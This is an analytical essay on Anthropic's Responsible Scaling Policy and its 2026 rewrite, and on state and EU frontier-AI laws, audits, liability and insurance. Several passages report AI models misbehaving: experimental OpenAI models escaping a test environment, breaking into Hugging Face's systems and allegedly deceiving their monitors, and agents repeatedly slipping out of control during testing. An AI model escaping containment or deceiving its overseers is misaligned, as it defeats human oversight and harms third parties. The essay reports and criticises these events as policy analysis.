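Anthropic called RSPs a "prototype" for regulation, and other companies and governments copied them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first RSP. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

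Voluntary copying was uneven, however. When Ho and Berg compared developers in June 2025, Anthropic had reported ten biological tests for its latest model, and OpenAI had reported four for its own. They found no sign that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had published any information on such tests.

But a law also needs rules that someone other than their author can apply, and the RSP is a much less convincing model for those. The CBRN threshold depends on the word "significantly". In a footnote to the 2024 policy, Anthropic admitted that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold", and it kept its list of worrying abilities confidential. Anthropic had a decent reason for the secrecy, since a list of the most useful kinds of help would also help attackers. Ho and Berg partly accept this reason but point out that Anthropic also left out harmless details, such as the range of possible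 scores in the trial.

A vague standard can work if a competent and impartial person applies it. Under the RSP, the chief executive and one of his employees apply it. In a LessWrong discussion, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one participant objected that a chief executive is "hugely incentivized" to release models. Another replied that the chief executive only approves or rejects a report, which has to make a positive case that the model is below the threshold. The same participant added that the earlier version hadn't fully specified its tests either. The reply is right about the earlier version, but it doesn't really answer the objection, because the chief executive still makes the decision when he approves or rejects the report.

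Anthropic also never stated how much risk it would tolerate. The policy refers to "acceptable" risk without giving a probability or a number of deaths. A limit on uplift doesn't set a limit on risk, because the resulting risk also depends on the baseline. Nearly tripling novices' yearly chance of causing a biological catastrophe hardly matters if that chance is one in a million, but it matters enormously if it is one in a hundred. In defence of the omission, nobody can estimate these probabilities well enough to justify a precise figure. But Anthropic wrote in the system card that it uses a probabilistic model to translate test results into real-world uplift. It did not publish the model, so a regulator would have nothing to check the limit of 2.8 against.

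The most damaging objection was that Anthropic can rewrite its own policy. In October 2024 it loosened several rules. It extended the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six, dropped the requirement to specify the tests in advance, and gave up a fixed safety margin between current models and the level considered dangerous. Signs that a model could survive and copy itself without human help would have triggered stronger safeguards under the first version of the policy, but triggered only more testing and faster preparation under the second.

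Anthropic had reasons for each change, and some are persuasive. For instance, the three-month interval had led to hurried tests. Anthropic also published the changes in a log, and its board had to approve them.

The next loosening is harder to defend. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic amended a footnote to the security standard. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The amended footnote excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defined as people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. These are the employees best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic called this a minor revision. It may be realistic, because a thief with legitimate access is very hard to stop. But if the standard had been law, Anthropic could not have narrowed it a week before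 having to meet it.

The essay *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum just before Claude Opus 4 launched, emphasises that plans like the Responsible Scaling Policy are voluntary and that the United States had no binding rules for frontier systems. Anthropic would not dispute this, since its own argument for a law began from the fact that outsiders could not verify whether a company kept its promises.

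### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's problems with its thresholds got worse as its models improved. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for AI research, but that confirming this required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0.

The original policy committed Anthropic to stop developing and deploying its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level. The new policy no longer contains that general pledge. As of version 3.4, from July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still promises a delay if the company has, or will very soon have, a model that can automate AI research and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until Anthropic has a strong argument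 that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

| | Version 2.0, October 2024 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards at a threshold | Anthropic must have them | One list of what Anthropic plans to do, and a more demanding one that it recommends to the whole industry |
| If they are not ready | Stopgaps; failing those, withdraw the model; pause training until security is ready | Delay if Anthropic has a significant lead; free to pause in other cases |
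| AI research threshold | Replacing an entry-level researcher, or doubling the pace of progress | Replacing the entire research staff at a competitive cost, or doubling the pace of progress |
| Published documents | Summaries of the reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals |
| Outside review | Annual, on procedure only | The same, plus a review of the Risk Report itself in some cases |

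The roadmap contains goals such as finding new ways to protect weights from the best-equipped attackers. Anthropic publicly grades its own progress on these goals, but they are not binding. The Risk Reports are a real improvement on what came before. In them, Anthropic has to explain how a model's abilities, the threats and the safeguards fit together, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. If the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals are creating the risk anyway, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can no longer approve it without the agreement of the board and the trust.

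Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, thresholds fixed in advance had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now passed most of the quick biological tests, so Anthropic could not argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial had not helped much, because better models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the evidence was too uncertain to persuade many of them. Second, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might not be able to achieve the safeguards for the higher levels alone. The RAND Corporation had described the highest of its security standards for model weights, meant to withstand the most capable states, as "currently not possible".

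Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but decided that this would go against the purpose of the policy. It deserves some credit for that decision, since fewer people would have noticed weak definitions.

A collective-action problem underlies these reasons, and Anthropic describes it in the policy itself. Society's safety depends on the total risk from all developers. Suppose three careless companies each create a 1% chance of catastrophe per year and a careful one adds 0.2%. If the careful company stops, the total falls only from about 3.2% to 3%, and the world loses that company's safety research and its influence on the others. Under these assumptions, pausing alone achieves little and may do harm.

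But any developer that believes it is more careful than the rest can make this argument, and most of them probably believe this about themselves. If they all act on the argument, nobody pauses. The assumption that Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes the world safer is also very convenient for Anthropic, and outsiders cannot easily check it.

A footnote in the 2024 version foreshadowed the change. It allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then publicly acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. In 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals pushed on, had "not yet arisen", but it gave up the general promise in anticipation.

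### Refutation, or a reason to bind everyone

The rewrite contradicts part of what Anthropic claimed in 2024, that companies could follow RSPs and still compete. The claim held for ASL-3, but Anthropic no longer expects it to hold at the higher levels, where the danger is greatest and the safeguards are most expensive, unless others are bound too. The October 2024 post did not include this condition, and no evidence at the time justified omitting it. However, Anthropic's new view is a forecast. The company withdrew its pledge to pause before a pause had caused it any loss, so nobody learned what a company would lose by keeping such a pledge.

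The same events strengthen the case for regulation. Anthropic published its policy before its main rivals had one and promoted the idea to the rest of the industry. If even Anthropic will not promise to stop on its own, it would be unwise to expect that promise from its rivals. A law that applied to every competitor would remove Anthropic's stated reason for dropping the pledge.

But it would have to be a different kind of law from the minimum Anthropic described in 2024. If companies must publish a policy but can choose what is in it, any of them can rewrite the burdensome requirements when it is time to meet them, as Anthropic did. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic's own chief executive determined whether its arguments for safety were adequate. Anthropic now writes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and make that determination.

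By 2026 Anthropic was using a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the laws that the RSP had helped to inspire. The RSP uses the term "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense, for the most severe harms that AI could cause, such as threats to human existence, and does not adopt any law's definition.

Anthropic then revised the policy four times. In version 3.1, on 2 April, it clarified its threshold for AI research and stated explicitly that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2, on 29 April, was more substantial. It lets the trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and requires the trust to approve the reviewers. In version 3.3, on 26 May, Anthropic redefined the threshold for new types of chemical and biological weapon. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

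The July version still requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the trust asks for one, or if a model has crossed the new, higher threshold for AI research and the public version of the report also omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. It still has no threshold for cyberattacks, the danger that led Anthropic to hold back Claude Mythos Preview three months earlier.

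## Requiring developers to publish safety policies and test results

The transparency element of Anthropic's October 2024 proposal would require developers to publish a policy like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), describing their capability thresholds and safeguards "at a high level". They would also have to publish risk evaluations for each new generation of models. Anthropic asked only for "some mechanism" to check that both were accurate. Companies could still rewrite their policies, but they would have to do so publicly. Anthropic acknowledged the main weakness of transparency, which is that companies "could simply declare very weak safety and security practices".

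California, New York and Illinois have since turned the first two duties into law. The third has had less success, and Anthropic was among those who dropped it. Anthropic's more detailed proposal, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025), would have developers certify their own compliance and doesn't mention any outside check.

| | What developers publish | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Outside check | Maximum penalty | In force |
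|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposal, July 2025 | Safety policy; test summary for each model | None | None | Not specified, but lying about compliance would be illegal | Not a law |
| SB 53, California | Safety policy; report with each new model | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | None | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | The same | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger | None | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |
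| SB 315, Illinois | The same | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger | Annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027; policy and audits from January 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Summaries, where the public needs them to assess or reduce risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

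All of these place the heaviest duties on the largest developers. The European Commission's code differs most from the rest. Companies sign it voluntarily, as a way to show that they meet binding duties in the EU's AI Act, which sets the fines. They send their full safety policies and model reports to a regulator, the AI Office.

New York's law was originally harsher. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, after negotiating with lawmakers, signed an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendment cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. But New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can add reporting and publication requirements without a new statute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. This power is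 close to the flexibility Anthropic wanted in 2024.

### The safety policy

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The statute, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects the framework must cover. They include how the company defines its capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it handles the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. New York and Illinois use nearly the same list.

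Researchers can use these documents to compare companies. Employees can compare them with what happens at work and report discrepancies. The main difference from a voluntary RSP is that the Attorney General can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework. When Anthropic missed a testing deadline under its RSP in 2024, it had to admit the lapse but faced no other consequence.

California's SB 53 may also have broadened the risks that companies address in writing. Anthropic's RSP has no threshold for cyberattacks, but the Frontier Compliance Framework it wrote for SB 53 covers "cyber offense" alongside CBRN weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. The framework uses tiers to judge a model's abilities in these areas. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision, so Anthropic had little choice but to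 cover them.

The requirement's weak point is its wording. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that an earlier draft required a protocol describing the company's testing procedures "in specific detail". The final law requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten subjects. A company could write that its experts review all test results before a release, and it would be very hard to prove that it had departed from that approach. It would be much easier to prove that a company had broken a promise to test every model for a particular ability, with a particular pass mark. Because the law punishes broken promises but sets no minimum for how specific they must be, a cautious lawyer will advise the company to promise less.

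Companies can also change their frameworks. If a change is material, SB 53 gives them 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. If the security standard that Anthropic narrowed in May 2025 had been part of such a framework, the law would have required the company to explain the change, which would have been somewhat useful, but would not have prevented it.

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote that the law ensured that companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later it openly gave up its general pledge to pause, which was consistent with that statement. But the law's requirement that companies follow their published frameworks didn't cover the pledge, because the pledge was in the RSP, a voluntary policy that Anthropic had kept separate from its compliance framework. A company can therefore keep its boldest promises in a document that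 the law doesn't require it to follow.

SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. A false claim about the RSP could therefore break the law, even though failing to follow the RSP might not.

### The test results

When a large developer in California releases a new model, it has to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can include these in the system card that most companies already write. This rule would have required Google to publish the summaries when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Google published its first safety report on the model about three weeks after the release.

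Outsiders can use these reports to find real faults, as Ho and Berg did in Anthropic's danger limits. But SB 53 would not have given them the secret grading rubric, because the law requires only summaries.

Selective testing is a more serious problem. The law requires a developer to summarize only the assessments it carries out under its own framework, so the developer decides what it will have to report when it writes that framework. If the framework includes no chemical tests, the report will contain no chemical results. The law also doesn't require the details a reader would need to judge a test, such as the number of participants in an uplift trial. Under the law, companies are "encouraged, but not required" to match the best practice in their industry. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, which makes them easier to compare but no more detailed.

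Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the type of information they removed, give a reason, and keep the full version for five years. Some secrecy is unavoidable, but the developer decides what is too sensitive, and outside readers cannot tell whether a detail was removed because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

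Timing limits the value of the reports too. A developer can publish the report and release the model simultaneously, which leaves outsiders no time to object. More importantly, a developer doesn't have to publish a report on a model that it only uses or tests internally, so a report due on release comes too late for accidents that happen before then. In July 2026, for example, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

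SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of risk from using their models internally. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose. Under the EU code, signatories normally send the AI Office a full report on a model, rather than a summary, before they put it on the market. But the public learns less than under SB 53, because signatories need to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risk.

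### Incident reports

Anthropic did not ask for incident reporting in its October post. SB 53 requires it within 15 days, the deadline Anthropic had wanted in SB 1047. New York and Illinois set a 72-hour deadline, counted from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened.

In California the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which can pass them on to other authorities, and the public cannot request them. From January 2027 the office must publish an anonymized annual summary. Only a handful of companies are large enough to produce frontier models, so an informative summary will be difficult to keep anonymous.

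The law defines a reportable incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law reserves that term for single events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The remaining case is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, which counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

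The attack on Hugging Face may not fit any of these. As far as anyone has reported, it injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, which leaves deception. California has accused OpenAI's models of trying to deceive the systems that monitored them. The company could reply that the attack began in a test of hacking ability, or that it did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Neither reply is obviously right, but it is odd that anyone could argue over whether one of the year's most alarming AI accidents qualifies.

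OpenAI seems to have noticed the gap too. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked the state in August to go beyond reporting. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for events such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information, and to set stronger security requirements throughout development. A developer cannot report an incident it doesn't notice, so a monitoring duty would make the reporting duty more useful, provided the definition of an incident were also widened.

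### Letting someone check

Legislators tried more than once to include the verification that Anthropic had asked for in 2024. A draft of SB 53 would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill. New York's earlier drafts also required audits, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final act omits them. Illinois kept the requirement in SB 315, which its House passed 110 to 0 in May 2026 and Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July. Illinois thereby became the first state to require such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

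The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor must have experience working with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, although the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the material on site. In a signed report, the auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

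This closes part of the gap that Ho and Berg ran into. An auditor could ask to see a secret grading rubric and check whether staff had applied it as the published policy promised. The auditor would not have to judge whether the rubric was any good, because the audit is about compliance. A developer that promises very little and does it would probably pass. In this respect the Illinois audit resembles the yearly outside review in Anthropic's RSP, though Illinois makes the result public and applies the duty to Anthropic's competitors as well.

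The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, as companies do with their accountants, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. The state is poorly placed to notice leniency because the act entitles even the Attorney General only to a redacted copy of the report.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, raised a more practical objection: no credible system of independent AI auditing exists yet, as Tech Jacks Solutions reports. The objection has some merit, because many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them have worked for the developers and may own shares in them. But auditing firms have little reason to build up the skills before the law creates customers for them, and Illinois gave them about eighteen months to prepare. Established firms have already begun related work. Deloitte, for example, graded the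 weapons plans in Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4.

A separate California bill from 2025, AB 1405, provides for a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. The register could help a developer or a regulator find a reputable auditor, but SB 53 does not give auditors the right to see a frontier developer's records. The EU code goes further by expecting signatories to have independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none.

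Without audits, the main check on a developer is its own staff, and Anthropic's July 2025 proposal depends on them. It would make it illegal for a company to lie about its compliance, so existing whistleblower laws would protect an employee who exposes the lie. SB 53 has its own protections for employees who work on serious risks, but New York's law has none. In Illinois, large developers must also let such employees report concerns anonymously and give them monthly updates, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

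Employees know things that an auditor on an annual visit may never discover, so their reports are a useful addition to an audit. The reports would be a poor replacement for one, because employees can only report what they happen to see and risk their careers by doing so.

### Companies measured against their own words

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' published safety frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices found across all twelve would have scored 52%. Much of the improvement the researchers wanted was therefore already in some competitor's document, which supports Anthropic's hope that publication lets companies learn from each other. However, years of mostly voluntary publication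 had not led companies to adopt each other's best practices. The percentages depend on the choice of criteria, and a low score shows that a document is incomplete without showing that the company is careless.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on how well they had kept eight promises made to the US government in 2023, using only what the companies had disclosed. On average, the companies earned about half of the available points. For the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Some of those eleven may have had excellent security without disclosing it. Outsiders can't tell undisclosed security from no security, which is the best argument for a duty to disclose and also a reason not to read the scores as a measure of safety.

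The first public accusation under SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level to prevent a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. OpenAI disputes the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

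OpenAI denied any violation. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but said it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global tests of autonomous work. OpenAI also acknowledged that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

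Publication worked well here for detecting problems. A small group with no special access compared two public documents and found a possible violation within about a week. Publication was less useful for settling whether a violation had occurred. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, explained the interpretation in a report on the model at issue, and then used its own tests to judge whether the rule applied. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, and adding one would give companies a reason to write clearly. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the accusation remained unproven.

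The attack on Hugging Face led California Attorney General Rob Bonta to open an investigation in September 2026 and serve a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI told reporters that it looked forward to providing information and had already published its findings, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

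Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it knowingly tested dangerous models in a "flawed and exploitable" environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The allegations have not been tested in court, and OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found.

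Bonta's suit uses older laws to accuse OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unfair and fraudulent business practices. Press accounts of the suit do not mention a claim under SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risks from frontier models. One possible reason is SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. Another is that SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, while the older laws let the state ask for profits and court-ordered changes. Bonta may also have wanted claims that courts already know how to handle.

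The case also suggests that a state can learn little from published documents when something goes wrong. Bonta's office says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. The complaint describes OpenAI's response to the subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. This is one side's account, but SB 53 gives no one a routine right to inspect a developer's records, so California had to rely on subpoenas after the event.

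### What a published promise is worth

In a blunt criticism of disclosure laws, Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston said that SB 53 sets a very low floor, "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" that a company has to describe honestly and may change as needed. Large developers already publish such plans, so the law requires little new from them, and it allows them to tell customers and legislators that they comply with a safety statute. The penalties add little deterrence. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps them at $1 million per violation, an amount that the smallest company covered as a large developer under SB 53 takes in every eighteen hours or so.

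OpenAI's defence in the Hugging Face case gives this objection some support. Its spokesman cited the company's "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and its publication of technical and independent reports, as quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other companies can learn from those reports, but openness about an accident is not evidence that a company took adequate precautions beforehand.

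Defenders of disclosure can answer that once a company makes public claims, it can be punished for false ones. Bonta's suit relies on this idea, since it accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public with its promises about safety. The suit also weakens the argument for a new law, because California could bring that accusation under a statute that long predates SB 53. But SB 53 adds a duty to publish, so a careless developer can no longer avoid legal risk by promising nothing. It has to make written commitments, and the state can punish it for breaking them as well as for lying about them. That is a real gain, although the law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, and vague promises are hard to break.

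The other defence of this requirement, which Anthropic shares, is that the published policies and test results will help legislators write better laws. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to build evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology.

There has been little time for this to work. California's first annual summary of incidents is due in January 2027, as is its first review of whether the law's definitions still cover the right companies and models. Illinois will publish its first summary in 2029. In September 2026, before the new laws had produced the official record they were meant to create, a bipartisan group of state attorneys general urged Congress to act immediately on large AI models, citing reports of serious cyber incidents at several developers and warnings from people inside the industry.

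## Incentives that make published policies effective

A developer can comply with a disclosure law by publishing a weak safety policy and following it. Anthropic acknowledged this in its October 2024 post, and had told Governor Newsom ten weeks earlier that such companies would face only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval". Anthropic also wanted "harder incentives".

In the post, Anthropic suggested that a regulator could name the threats a policy must address, set the standards it must meet, or compare companies' policies and press those with weaker ones to improve. In its earlier letter to Newsom, Anthropic had suggested liability, insurance and private regulators as indirect incentives. It argued that AI companies were better placed than most to work out which practices prevent harm, so the law should reward the right outcome and let them choose the method.

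Each of these mechanisms needs somebody who can tell a good policy from a bad one.

| Mechanism | Who judges the policy | What they have to go on | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named threats | A regulator checks coverage; the company decides the rest | The policy itself | Before any harm |
| Set standards | A regulator | Its own view of good practice | Before any harm |
| Comparison | A regulator | Competitors' policies | Before any harm, at intervals |
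| Liability | A judge or jury | Internal records and expert witnesses | After the harm |
| Insurance | An insurer | Whatever the developer must reveal to get cover | Before cover starts, and at each renewal |
| Private regulators | A licensed firm, which the government judges in turn | Direct access and its own tests | Continuously |

### Three jobs for a regulator

Listing the threats that a policy must address requires the least expertise, because even an official who has never trained a model can see that a policy ignores cyberattacks. California has tried a mild form of this with SB 53, whose definition of catastrophic risk gave Anthropic little choice but to cover cyberattacks. But Anthropic also wanted "some standard of reasonableness", and SB 53 sets none for what a framework contains. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that the July version "does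 not prescribe any particular standards" and only makes developers explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, so on that reading a developer could comply by stating that it does not manage them.

To set standards, a regulator has to know in advance which practices work. Chinese officials set them without knowing this. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describe how a Chinese standards body turned the country's 2023 rules on generative AI into numerical requirements. A developer must keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Its model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and at most 5% of those it ought to answer. Hadfield and Clark say the effect of these requirements on quality and cost is unknown. Nobody can yet measure how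 much a model would help someone build a weapon as precisely as they can count refusals, and a regulator in a hurry will be tempted to set standards for whatever is easy to count.

Comparing companies avoids part of this problem because competitors' policies provide the standard. Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top" in which officials ask about policies, learn from the best, and hold a company to account if it is "obviously" below the bar. That would catch the worst cases but put no pressure on the leading company, whose own policy may not be very good. The best of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded scored 35%, so a regulator that brought every company up to that level would raise their scores only that far. The standard can also fall. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its general pledge to pause, which left its competitors with one less promise to match.

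### A court as the judge of the plan

SB 1047 would have left the judgement to the courts. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, and the California Legislature listed four things that would help a court decide whether they had:

1. the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol;
2. how faithfully the developer followed it;
3. whether it was worse than, comparable to or better than the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models;
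4. how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risk of critical harm.

All four items on the list were "relevant but not conclusive". SB 53 gives developers an incentive to be vague. The list would have reversed that incentive, because a vague protocol would have been evidence against the developer.

The Attorney General could have sued for damages and punitive damages on top of the fines, which could triple for repeat violations. The bill also barred developers from using contracts to shift the liability to customers, and it let a court treat several companies as one if a developer had split itself up to avoid paying.

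Anthropic praised this part of the bill to Newsom. It wrote that the bill clarified existing law so that developers might share responsibility for foreseeable misuse by others. It also wrote that linking liability to the quality of a developer's plan would encourage developers to write plans that work.

Unlike outside readers of a safety policy, courts can order a company to hand over its emails and test records. Relying on courts also means the state doesn't have to define a good safety policy in advance. But a judge or jury may know nothing about AI, and will examine the policy after a disaster, when any omission looks foolish. The first ruling on what counts as a good policy might come years after the catastrophe the law was supposed to prevent.

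Causation would be hard to prove too. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. A developer whose model had helped a terrorist would have argued that the internet offered the same help. The court would then have had to decide whether the model provided more help than the internet, a question that small trials have failed to settle.

### When a company has too little to lose

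The main objection to liability is that a company cannot lose more than it has. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose a safeguard lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. Its value is then

value to society = (1% − 0.5%) × total damage

value to the developer = (1% − 0.5%) × total damage, or × everything the developer has to lose, whichever is smaller

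| Damage | What the developer has to lose | Value to society | Value to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $5 billion | $2 billion | $25 million |
| $400 billion | $60 billion (Anthropic, early 2025) | $2 billion | $300 million |
| $400 billion | $852 billion (OpenAI, March 2026) | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| $10 trillion | $852 billion | $50 billion | $4.3 billion |

The $5 billion company would turn down a $30 million safeguard, even though the safeguard is worth more than sixty times that amount to everyone else.

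The objection depends heavily on a company's size, and the leading developers have grown enormously. The Anthropic figure comes from Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which put OpenAI at $300 billion at about the same time. A year later OpenAI was worth $852 billion, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026). On paper, a company of that size would bear the whole cost of a $400 billion catastrophe. The objection still holds for small developers and for the worst disasters, but it is now much weaker for the biggest companies and mid-sized catastrophes.

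A valuation isn't cash. Trout points out that OpenAI's assets are mostly intangible or consist of people who can leave, and that after a huge judgment its investors might put in more money or pull out. This matters most to the victims, who might get little from a bankrupt company, and less for deterrence, because the owners lose their stake either way.

A rich developer has more to gain from doubts about its share of the blame. If a court assigned it a quarter of the $400 billion and the attackers the rest, the safeguard would be worth $500 million to the company. If the victims also had only an even chance of winning, the safeguard would be worth $250 million to the company, an eighth of its value to society, even though the company could have paid for all the damage. Liability also fails for human extinction, however rich the developer is, because nobody would be left to sue.

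### Compulsory insurance

One fix is to require developers to buy insurance against catastrophes. An insurer, unlike an auditor, loses its own money if it is too lenient and a catastrophe follows, so it has reason to inspect the developer, charge more for bad practices, and refuse coverage if they are bad enough.

Companies would be unlikely to buy enough of this insurance voluntarily, since a company gains little from insuring against losses larger than it could ever pay. Trout expects ordinary business policies to exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Those exclusions would apply to much of what Anthropic means by catastrophic risk.

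Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of insurance. If the $5 billion developer had to buy that much, and the insurer priced it accurately, the safeguard would cut its premium by about $100 million a year (0.5% of $20 billion). Together with the $25 million from its own assets, the safeguard would be worth $125 million to the developer, which is five times as much as before but still only a sixteenth of the $2 billion.

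The same cover adds nothing to this sum for a company as rich as OpenAI, which could already lose the $20 billion. Trout accepts that insurers would do little about limited assets at the largest developers. He argues for insuring them because of other problems, such as overconfident founders, the race for market share, and the damage one company's accident would do to every developer's reputation.

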